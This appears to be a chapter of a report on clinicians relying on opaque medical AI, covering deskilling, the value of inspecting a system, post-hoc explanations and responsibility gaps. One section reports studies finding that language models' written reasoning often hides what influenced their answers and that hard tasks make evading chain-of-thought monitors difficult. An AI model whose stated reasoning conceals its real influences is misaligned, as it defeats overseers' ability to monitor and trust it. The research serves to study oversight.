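A clinician who can catch an AI system's mistakes now may be less able to do so after five years of working with it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. She may lose the knowledge and practice she needs to diagnose patients unaided, or she may keep her ability but lose confidence in it, and then follow the system when she should have overridden it. The paper argues that both losses are more dangerous with AI systems, which rarely give warning when they fail. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled an MRI scan, but a wrong AI output often looks like a correct one.

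Buijsman and colleagues don't regard every loss of skill as a problem. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, and a programmer who can no longer write some code by herself may still produce better code with AI than she did before. The loss matters more for people whose job is to check the system or who sometimes have to work without it.

Suppose a clinician's unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 60% while the system's stays at 85%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the system gets 150 wrong. She would have been right about 105 of these before and is now right about 90, so she can catch at most 15 fewer of the system's errors. But if the system breaks down and she has to work alone, she will make 100 more errors per 1,000 cases than she would have before. On these figures, the loss of skill does more harm during an outage than in everyday checking.

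Buijsman and colleagues cite evidence that is weaker than their argument. Financial professionals reported that as they came to rely on AI, they knew less about their customers and were less able to work without it, but these are their own impressions. Doctors became less confident in their diagnoses after relying on AI systems, which could mean that their skills had declined or that they had been overconfident before. Auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software did worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience. This compares actual performance, but firms that rely on such software may also train their staff differently.

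In another study, students used AI prompts to help them give each other feedback. When the researchers removed the prompts, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. Buijsman and colleagues concede that this may not be a loss of skill, because the study did not look at long-term effects. People usually do worse when they lose help, so a test for loss of skill has to compare their unaided work before and after a period of using AI.

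In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared results from four Polish colonoscopy centres before and after they introduced AI. In bowel examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, about 28% of the time before the introduction and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed, but it measured what doctors found rather than how they felt about their skills.

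Surveys mostly measure how much people worry about losing their skills. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that Anthropic studied 132 of its own engineers and that many feared losing their deeper coding skills. They may be right, but nobody tested how well they could code without AI.

### Remedies with some evidence

Rewarding accuracy has the most consistent support among the remedies in these experiments. In the film quiz, participants with access to AI got more answers right when money was at stake, in all three experiments that offered it. They also consulted the chatbot less often when they had the choice. But they still got only 14 to 17% of answers right, compared with 27 to 33% for people without AI. The stakes were a few cents, and nobody knows whether larger ones would help more. Doctors already have strong reasons to get a diagnosis right,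 so paying them for accuracy might add little.

The evidence that people decide better when they judge before seeing the AI's output is mixed, with a benefit in 2021 and none in the heart-sound trial. Even if decisions don't improve, having clinicians record their view first lets the hospital check later whether they or the system was right when the two disagreed.

In the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, combining separate human and AI judgments worked better than giving people AI advice, but no hospital has tried combining them this way. AI advisers that sometimes withhold advice may help confident users accept good advice, but they could also put off the people who most want guidance.

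Other remedies are plausible but untested. Clubic describes the habits of Addy Osmani, an engineer at Anthropic, who writes down a hypothesis before he starts an agent on a serious task and later asks it to list the choices and assumptions it made. Such a list might have helped the analysts in Anthropic's trial notice how many choices the agent had influenced. Duke Health's *Comment* argues that clinicians can oversee a system only if they know how it works, have time to assess its outputs, and have the authority to challenge it and the practical means to intervene. The physicians in the heart-sound trial were free to disagree with the system, but most did not recognise that it was failing.

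The paper on that trial suggests monitoring whole organisations, because patterns across thousands of decisions can reveal what no individual reviewer would notice. If a hospital follows up 200 cases, a fall in the system's accuracy from 90% to 60% would show up as 80 errors instead of 20. Neely adds that organisations should plant known errors among the outputs and count how many their reviewers catch. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20, the hospital learns that it cannot rely on their review alone, though the test does not itself improve anyone's judgement. The hospital should plant the errors in old or simulated cases, where a missed one can't harm a patient.

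## What is lost when the adviser's reasoning cannot be inspected

A hospital can plant errors and count how many its clinicians catch, even if nobody understands how the system works. The clinician with the doubtful scan seems to need some understanding of it, because she cannot tell whether its output of "disease present" already takes into account her patient's abnormal blood value. His risk of disease is 66% if the system has not used that value and 33% if it fully has ("How much advice should change a decision"). How much she loses by not knowing depends on why she cannot find out and what she would do with the answer.

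### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, so a system can be opaque to a clinician but not to the engineer who built it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in machine learning does not come from people's limitations and would remain even if people overcame them.

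*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) starts from three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. A company or a state may keep a system's workings secret. The people who use it may lack the technical skill to understand them. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow, because machine learning has adjusted millions of numbers to fit the data, and those numbers don't correspond to concepts people use.

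*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity to divide this complexity further. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data led to the system's settings. Inference opacity means that they cannot explain why a certain input leads to a certain output. The clinician faces inference opacity. A developer who wants to know how the system came to misread scans from one scanner faces training opacity as well.

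The table shows how secrecy, lack of skill and complexity can each prevent her from answering four questions about the output.

| Question | Secrecy | Lack of skill | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence did the system use? | The maker does not say whether it receives blood values | She has a list of inputs but cannot interpret it | She knows that it received the value, but not whether the value affected this output |
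| How did it weigh the evidence? | The maker does not release the model | She needs someone to explain it to her | Nobody can describe the weighing in a form that a person could check |
| Whose values does it reflect? | She does not know the cut-off for "present" | She sees a cut-off of 20%, but not that it makes a missed disease count four times as much as a false alarm | Training may have produced a trade-off that nobody chose |
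| Is this patient outside its range? | She does not know whom the maker tested it on | She cannot judge whether her patient resembles them | Nobody knows which unusual features would upset it |

A purchasing contract or a regulator can end secrecy, and a colleague who knows statistics can make up for a clinician's lack of skill. Neither removes complexity, but the maker of even a very large network can still say which inputs it receives, which patients took part in the tests and where the cut-off lies.

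A list of inputs can still mislead. *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025) cites a study in which AI models learned to detect patients' race from medical images such as X-rays, which trained professionals could not do. The models succeeded even after the researchers accounted for obvious clues such as body type and tissue density. A hospital that removes race from the inputs therefore cannot assume the system no longer uses it.

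### What it is worth to look inside

Suppose the clinician sees the output and thinks the system is equally likely to have used the blood value fully or not at all. Either kind of error counts as a loss of 1. Her patient's risk is then the average of 66% and 33%, or just under 50%. Her expected loss is about 0.50 if she leaves him untreated and slightly higher if she treats him.

Now suppose she can find out. If the system has not used the value, she treats him and has a 34% chance of being wrong. If it has, she does not treat him and has a 33% chance of being wrong. Her expected loss is about 0.34 on average, so finding out is worth 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16. Over 1,000 decisions like this one, it would prevent about 160 errors. In general,

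value of inspection = min over a of EL(a) − average over r of [ min over a of EL(a | r) ]

where a is an act, r an answer that the inspection might give, and EL the expected loss. This is Good's theorem restated in terms of losses, so the value is never negative for someone who uses the answer correctly. It also follows the rule for reopening a settled decision. There is a one in two chance that the answer will change what she does, the change would reduce her expected loss by 0.32, and the product is 0.16. She should look inside if doing so costs less than that.

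The figure is lower if she thought the two possibilities equally likely before she ran the system. The output is evidence of overlap, because a system that fully uses the blood value flags 90% of patients who have it, compared with 41% for a system that does not use it. The output therefore raises the chance of overlap from 50% to 69%. Without inspecting the system, she would leave the patient untreated. Inspection has only a 31% chance of changing that decision, so it is worth about 0.10.

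Inspection has no value for this patient if every answer would lead to the same act. If missing the disease is four times as bad as treating unnecessarily, the treatment threshold is 20%. Both 33% and 66% are above it, so she should treat him whatever the system used. If unnecessary treatment is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and she should not treat him. When the threshold is between 33% and 66%, the answer can change her decision, but the value of inspection can still be small. For example, if missing the disease is 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, the threshold is 40%, and inspection is worth about 0.08 times the harm of an unnecessary treatment. If the output had been "disease absent", his risk would have been 5% or 1%, and she would have had no reason to ask if the two errors were equally bad.

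The hospital may be able to answer the question once for many patients. If the system never receives blood values, it lacks them for every patient it assesses. With 200 flagged patients like this one each year, an answer that prevents an average of 0.16 errors per patient would prevent about 32 errors a year. But if the clinician wants to know whether a particular smudge on a scan led to the output, she has to ask again for every patient, in the few minutes she has. Hospitals should therefore usually get good documentation of the whole system before they pay for explanations of single outputs.

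### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers think thorough testing can largely replace inspection, as it often does with drugs. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes much more tissue than other operations for breast cancer, because in theory it would stop the cancer returning. Trials later showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. A well-tested result that nobody can explain can therefore be a better guide than an untested theory. According to *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends interpretability, some opponents call putting it before accuracy a "lethal prejudice".

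According to Hatherley and colleagues, Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) identifies three problems that interpretability is meant to solve. Clinicians who don't understand how a system reached its output may not be justified in accepting it, may not notice that the system discriminates, and may not be able to resolve disagreements with it rationally. Krishnan argues that such problems can often be solved in other ways. A system's good track record can justify accepting its output, and a hospital can detect discrimination by comparing error rates between groups. Disagreements are harder to resolve without seeing the system's reasoning, as Dr Parker found when she couldn't tell whether she and the system differed about facts or values.

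Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing the output of a reliable process even if they cannot follow it. Durán had developed the view with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. Their grounds for trusting a simulation include checks of its code and results, tests of whether small changes upset the results, its past successes and failures, and experts' knowledge of the subject.

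Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations don't remove opacity. Suppose a second program, P, shows how an opaque system, A, classifies moles by size, shape and colour. The user now has an appealing picture, but she needs a reason to believe it represents A correctly. If P is also opaque, the problem has only moved from A to P.

This shows that someone has to check an explanation, but it doesn't show that checking is impossible. If P attributes an output to the colour of a mole, a developer can change the colour in the image and see whether the output changes. If P passes many tests like this, it is a reliable guide to A. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, a user would then be justified in believing P without seeing inside it.

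They think a physician who has good reason to believe an output must still deliberate about whether acting on it is desirable. For example, a reliable system may justify the clinician in believing that a patient's risk is 12%, but the clinician still has to decide whether to treat him. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and begin with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

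Even a good record can justify only so much confidence in a system's advice about a particular patient, because the record is an average. A system that is right about 900 of 1,000 patients may be right about 855 of the 900 without a metal implant, or 95%, but only 45 of the 100 with one. The hospital can publish separate figures for patients with implants, but it cannot do this for every combination of features. Ten yes-or-no features divide patients into 1,024 groups, so a test on 10,000 patients would leave an average of about ten in each group. Someone has to judge which differences matter, and knowing how the system works helps. Drug trials have the same limit, which is one reason doctors also use what they know about the body when deciding whether a trial's result applies to a patient with failing kidneys.

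Suppose a system predicts that a treatment would give a patient 30 months on average. He may not need to know why if its predictions have been accurate for people like him. The reason becomes useful if he differs from them. For example, the figure may be low because many earlier patients lived far from a hospital and stopped the treatment early, whereas he lives next door to one.

A record can also go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Suppose the hospital starts scanning people at lower risk, so that only 2% of them have the disease instead of 10%. The system still detects 90% of patients who have it and clears 80% of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 18 of the 20 with the disease and 196 of the 980 without it. A flagged patient's risk, before the clinician adds her own findings, has fallen from 33% to about 8%. The clinician would not have learned this by inspecting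 the system, but the hospital could have noticed it by tracking whom it scans. A new scanner can do more damage by changing the detection rates. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity as a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: making sure that a system still works in new circumstances, and getting the best decisions from clinicians and machines together.

Accuracy tests miss some errors because the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a project from years earlier in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model made of readable rules learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the data died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the prediction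 to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that they could not see.

Reliabilists can reply that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to rely on it for what would happen to them without that care, which nobody had tested the models on. That is a good reply, but the people in charge could read the rule, and that is how they found out they were asking the wrong question.

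### Advice that a clinician can criticise

Lim and colleagues accept that one can test a system's reliability and fairness without knowing how it works, but argue that transparency also lets clinicians engage critically with advice. In one of their examples, a doctor favours treatment X and a transparent system recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. She changes her mind and will remember the disposition when she sees her next patient. If the system had been opaque and she had followed it, this patient would have done just as well, but the doctor would not have learned about the disposition.

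If the system is opaque, Lim and colleagues think she faces a dilemma. She can stick to treatment X, although the system is right more often than she is, or she can follow the system against her own judgment without knowing where her judgment went wrong. They think she may lose her integrity if she follows the system.

The dilemma seems less severe than they suggest. A doctor who concludes from the system's record that she should defer to it on this kind of question is acting on her own convictions, even if she would have chosen differently without it. The system's better record also doesn't settle the matter if she knows something relevant that the system plausibly did not consider, which is one of Lange's defeaters. The benefit to her learning is more convincing, because a record of accuracy cannot provide it. But learning takes time, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that critical engagement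 may not be worthwhile in an emergency.

They don't claim that hospitals should always prefer transparent systems, since an opaque one may be more accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even to more accurate opaque ones, and holds that designers should take this into account. The formula in *Beyond AI advice* shows how a less accurate system could lead to better decisions. Suppose a clinician is right 70% of the time on her own, an opaque system 90%, and an interpretable one 87%. If she responds to the opaque system as people did in the ten datasets, accepting 34% of the correct advice that contradicts her and rejecting 80% of the incorrect advice, she will be right about 78% of the time. If she rejects the same share of incorrect advice from the interpretable system, she will do better with it as long as she accepts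 more than about 37% of the correct advice that contradicts her, so seeing the reasons would only have to make a small difference to outweigh the three points of accuracy.

Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. This fits the argument about learning and criticism, which applies only when someone is there to criticise the advice.

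### What explanations add

Most attempts to open up complex systems use post-hoc explanations, which a second program works out from the inputs and outputs of the first. One method, LIME, makes many small alterations to a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs:

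prediction = average + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

For example, a predicted risk of 40% might start from an average risk of 10%, add 22 points for the scan and 10 for the blood value, and subtract 2 for the patient's age. The clinician would have evidence that the system used the blood value, and could lean towards the lower estimate of his risk. She still wouldn't know whether the blood value should have added 10 points. *Data over dialogue* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that research on explaining medical AI has neglected the justification of its outputs.

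Hatherley and colleagues set out the case against post-hoc explanations before defending them. Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model completely would be the same model, making the original unnecessary. She also says that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, explain nothing "except where the network is looking". In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

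Hatherley and colleagues reply that approximations can be useful. Scientific models are often literally false but still help people understand the world, and people rely on human experts whose explanations may not match the process that led to their judgments. They also cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs, which could help a clinician decide how much weight to give the output.

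The clinician's case shows how accurate an explanation has to be to help her. If the two possibilities are again equally likely after the output, an explanation that is right 80% of the time about whether the system used the blood value is worth about 0.09 to her, compared with 0.16 for one that is always right. An explanation that is right half the time is worth nothing. If it is right only 30% of the time and she believes it, her expected loss is about 0.07 higher than with no explanation. Rudin is right that explanations are imperfect, but one can still be worth having if someone has measured how often it is right.

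Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions have had mixed results. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

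Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI model's errors. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with image-based explanations, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. The explanations could highlight parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but this did not reliably make clinicians wary. Lim and colleagues attribute the result to clinicians' limited knowledge of AI and call for better design and training.

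In a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024), described by Hatherley and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with explanations, given as highlighted images, than with the black-box system alone. Experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

Some of the disagreement is about how to read the same results. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues as evidence that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Lim and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that explanations reduced over-reliance, though they say the effect depended on the kind of explanation and the subject.

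In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. The model's explanations made them rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. But people relied less on incorrect answers if the model also gave sources, or if its explanation contradicted itself. By contrast, an AI system's reasons seldom led Rosenbacke's physicians or Anthropic's analysts to reject its conclusions.

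These results make sense if an explanation mainly helps people who can use it to check the answer. A radiologist can check the highlighted spot for a lesion, and someone given a source can open it. In a 2023 study using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the system's answer easier to verify. An explanation that is as hard to check as the original question may just make the answer sound better. This does not explain every result, because many clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could presumably have noticed that the explanation pointed to the wrong part of the X-ray.

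Even a faithful explanation can be hard to use. Lim and colleagues discuss an example from Muralidharan and colleagues in which a system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a man called Hal, partly because he plays badminton. Lim and colleagues suggest that badminton might stand for an active life, and that Hal's doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal wants from his remaining time. That conversation may be worthwhile, but the doctor would be guessing what badminton stands for. Badminton could equally reflect a quirk in the training data, as asthma did in the pneumonia models.

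### When a language model writes out its reasons

A language model can avoid the badminton problem by giving reasons in medical terms. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. If these steps reflected what produced the answer, a clinician could read them to find out whether the system had used the blood value.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

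*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) found some unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. Models were asked pairs of questions such as whether X was larger than Y and whether Y was larger than X. They sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must have been wrong, and the consistent pattern of these answers suggested that something other than the stated arguments was producing them. This happened in 13% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini, but in fewer than 1% with several of the strongest models of the time.

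A written chain of thought is more informative if the model needs it to solve the problem. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on tasks too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, which may be why models so often don't mention the hints they use. A long calculation of a drug dose is therefore probably a better guide to what the system did than a paragraph defending a one-word diagnosis.

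All three papers tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may behave differently, but not necessarily better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability, roughly how well people can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in an earlier model. According to Fortune (2026), several AI safety experts fear that Astra's architecture will encourage other companies to go further, until humans cannot follow any of the steps.

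The clinician can treat stated reasoning as an argument or as evidence of what influenced the system's answer. If a chatbot advises against a drug because it raises potassium and the patient's potassium is already high, she can check both claims. If true, they count against the drug whether or not they led to the chatbot's answer. The experiments give her reason to be careful when she treats the reasoning as evidence of what influenced the answer. If she typed "I suspect pneumonia" and the chatbot answers "pneumonia", her own suspicion may have produced the agreement, even if the stated reasons mention only the scan. This is another reason to give the chatbot a neutral description of the case.

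Even treating it as an argument is risky. Lim and colleagues consider a second AI system that makes up justifications for the first one's recommendations. They compare it to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. If he can argue convincingly for any decision, including a bad one, his argument is no evidence that the decision is right. The clinician can partly protect herself by asking the system for the best case against its recommendation and checking the facts on both sides.

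### What people can find out from outside

The question worth 0.16 to the clinician may be easy to answer without seeing inside the system. At the flag rates given above, the system would have flagged about eight of the last 20 patients with an abnormal blood value if it ignores that value, and about 18 if it fully uses it. The hospital can count the flagged patients in an afternoon. A figure in between, such as 13, would suggest partial overlap, and the hospital would then need to check how many of the flagged patients had the disease.

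The clinician can also rerun the case with a normal blood value. If the output stays the same, the system may still have used the abnormal result, because a nurse's note in the same record might mention it. She has to change the note too, and preferably repeat the comparison with several patients' records, because the same change can affect the output for one patient and not another. She should also avoid creating patients who could not exist, since the system's response to them is weak evidence of how it responds to real ones.

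Altered inputs can reveal values too. Dr Parker could not work out b, the weight the system gives a major bleed relative to a dangerous clot, from a single recommendation. Suppose the system reports its risk estimates, and a full dose lowers the risk of a clot by one percentage point compared with a short course. She enters invented patients with higher and higher risks of bleeding, and the recommendation switches to the short course when the full dose adds four percentage points to the risk of a bleed. At that point, the extra harm from bleeding equals the harm avoided from clots, so 1 = 4b and b is 0.25. If her patient's own b is 1.5, she knows to use the risk estimates and ignore the recommendation.

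The test fails if the system reports only its recommendation. A system that halved every risk of bleeding and doubled b would recommend the same treatments, so Dr Parker could not tell a mistake about the facts from a difference in values. Makers should therefore report risks separately from recommendations. A patient can then apply his own values, and nobody needs to understand the network that produces the risks.

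A second system is another source of evidence. If the only evidence is one flag and the base rate is 10%, the patient's risk is 33%. A second flag from an equally accurate and independent system raises it to 69%. If the second system is nearly a copy of the first, the risk stays close to 33%. Companies often train systems on the same public data, so a hospital should compare the systems' errors on past cases before it treats agreement as confirmation. Even when the systems are similar, disagreement can warn a clinician that the case is unusual for at least one of them.

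These methods work least well for a patient unlike anyone in the records. The hospital can tell that he is unusual by comparing him with the patients in the maker's tests. But the system then has no relevant track record, nobody knows how it should respond to an altered input, and a second system may be just as far outside its range. An accurate account of how the first system reached its output would be most valuable here, if anyone could provide one. Without it, the clinician should treat the output as weak evidence and rely more on her own examination and on colleagues who have seen similar patients. The patient may also ask why she chose his treatment, and the system's track record would be only part of an answer (see "Answering for a decision whose reasoning cannot be inspected").

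## Answering for a decision whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Suppose the clinician defers to the output "disease present" and starts treatment. The drug causes a major bleed, and a later test shows that the patient never had the disease. The patient may ask whether the clinician is to blame and why she treated him. Even if she is not to blame, she could have little to say in answer to the second question.

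### What hidden reasoning does to knowledge and control

On a common view, people are responsible for an action only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), says roughly that a person must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to decide freely and choose between suitable alternatives based on those facts.

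The clinician knew the output, the system's record and the patient's abnormal blood value. She didn't know whether the system had already used that value, so she couldn't tell whether his risk was 66% or 33%. Her ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have avoided it. If the maker's documentation explains how the system uses blood values and she never read it, she is partly at fault. If the hospital could have settled the question by counting flagged patients in its records, the hospital is mainly at fault. If nobody could have found out, she has a good excuse.

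She also had less control than it seems. She could have overridden the output with one click, but control over a choice involves being able to choose differently when there is good reason to, and some of the reasons were hidden from her. If a quirk of the scanner had produced the flag, there would have been good reason to override it, but she would have started treatment anyway. She kept control only where she could see the reasons herself, for example if the patient had a metal implant or mentioned an old operation.

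### The responsibility gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a buyer can't be expected to allow for that. The maker transfers control to the user through operating instructions, written or implied.

This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because its maker then loses the ability to predict what it will do, which its user never had. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. Society can either stop using them, which he thinks is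 unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

Matthias also discusses a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use where there is no senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A false alarm can cause a healthy person a lot of expense and distress, but he thinks we can't justly blame the programmer, who did the best he could, if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. In a footnote, he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this the "trivial solution" and rejects it because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available.

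Hospitals now often pair experts with AI systems whose reasoning cannot be inspected, but expert oversight is harder than it sounds. A radiologist can verify a diagnosis if she can find the lesion herself. Otherwise, she accepts the blame by signing off on the diagnosis but adds no knowledge or control.

Matthias's conclusion is too sweeping, because people can be responsible for harms they could not predict individually. Suppose a hospital uses a system that misses 10% of cases of a disease, and 500 of its patients have the disease each year. The hospital can't know which patients the system will miss, but it can expect about 50 missed cases a year and has to answer for accepting them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that philosophers disagree about whether responsibility is ever really absent in such cases, but he thinks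 it is clear that opacity can make it much harder to account for a mistake.

Harm that is nobody's fault is also nothing new. Matthias mentions a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm because his signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. It is more worrying if nobody is to blame because everyone assumed somebody else was checking.

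### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what kind of control would keep people responsible. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because her job might consist of pressing a button whenever a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

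The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the pictures fails this condition. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A diagnostic system would fail in the same way if it recognised sick patients by the scanner that hospitals use for urgent cases.

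A hospital can improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely handle cyclists. Similarly, if a system misreads scans of patients with metal implants, the hospital can send those patients straight to a radiologist.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. The same person must meet both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This could easily happen in a hospital if the maker's engineers know that the system does badly with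 implants and expect clinicians to allow for it, while the clinicians know that they are responsible for the diagnosis but think the system can handle implants.

People can also be responsible for an outcome because of what they did or failed to do earlier. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems, and pilots normally defer to them in a split-second emergency. A pilot can override the system, for instance if the pilot of the other plane is obviously ignoring his own. He has no time to assess the system then, so he has to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check for him. If he could have done this and didn't, he may be responsible for a crash that he could no longer prevent. If he reasonably relied on engineers who had done their work badly, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers therefore have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly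 difficult.

These conditions help determine who should have known what, but they do not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both. It is also hard to show that an opaque system meets the tracking condition. A hospital, for example, can only test the system on varied cases and judge whether it responds well enough.

### Deferring and overriding when both turn out badly

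Dr Evans and Dr Osei work at a hospital that tells clinicians to follow the system's positive readings unless one of Lange's defeaters applies. After the system flags Dr Evans's patient, his risk of disease is 66%. She looks for defeaters, finds none and treats him, but he is healthy and the drug harms him. The system also flags Dr Osei's patient, but when she examined him she felt something that the system could not have used, and this makes his risk only 12% even after the flag. That is below the treatment threshold of 20%, so she overrides the system, but he has the disease and becomes seriously ill.

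Neither doctor is to blame, because each made the best decision given what she could know. If Dr Evans treated 100 patients like hers, about 34 would be healthy, but leaving all 100 untreated would be worse. If Dr Osei left 100 patients like hers untreated, about 12 would have the disease, but treating them all would give a dangerous drug to the other 88, who are healthy. Dr Osei could examine the patient and understood why her finding mattered. Dr Evans understood less about her case, but the tracing condition can still be met if whoever approved the policy knew how the system performed and accepted responsibility for its use.

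Suppose that Dr Evans had ignored a metal implant because she was in a hurry, and that Dr Osei had overridden the system only because she dislikes computers. Both would be to blame, but perhaps not equally. In the earlier example, where the clinician is right 70% of the time and the system 85%, always ignoring the system leads to 300 errors per 1,000 cases and always following it leads to 150. If blame depends on how much risk someone carelessly takes, careless overriding is worse than careless deferring within the system's validated range, but the reverse could easily be true for patients with implants.

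Reviewers are likely to judge a wrong override more harshly than a wrong deferral merely because of what the patient's file records. After a wrong override, the file contains a correct warning that the clinician rejected. If she wrongly defers, it shows that she agreed with the system's output and may not mention any doubts she had. Dr Osei's 12 sick patients will all look like victims of negligence, while nobody will investigate the 88 she rightly left alone. If the hospital punishes her for the 12, her colleagues will learn to follow the system even when they have good reason not to. The hospital should judge her by what she knew at the time and by how such overrides turn out in general.

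### Whether reliability is an adequate answer

Matthias points out that calling someone responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that it is fitting to react to her with, for example, resentment or praise. A doctor who deferred to the system because she wanted to go home can explain why she did it, and she is to blame. Dr Evans is not to blame, but she still owes her patient an explanation. Can she say, "The system is reliable, and I had no reason to think it was wrong about you"?

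In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina considers a parent deciding whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. An AI system has processed a photograph and reports how likely it is that the animal is a dog. Its advertised success rate is high but holds only for pictures like those it was built from, because it recognises wolves by the snow in the picture. If the animal turns out to be a wolf, "I thought it was a dog" explains the parent's decision but does not justify it. She also has to show that she had good reason to rely on the system. Babushkina distinguishes being responsible for a decision afterwards from being responsible in making it. Being ready to take the blame does not by itself protect the parent's children from a wolf.

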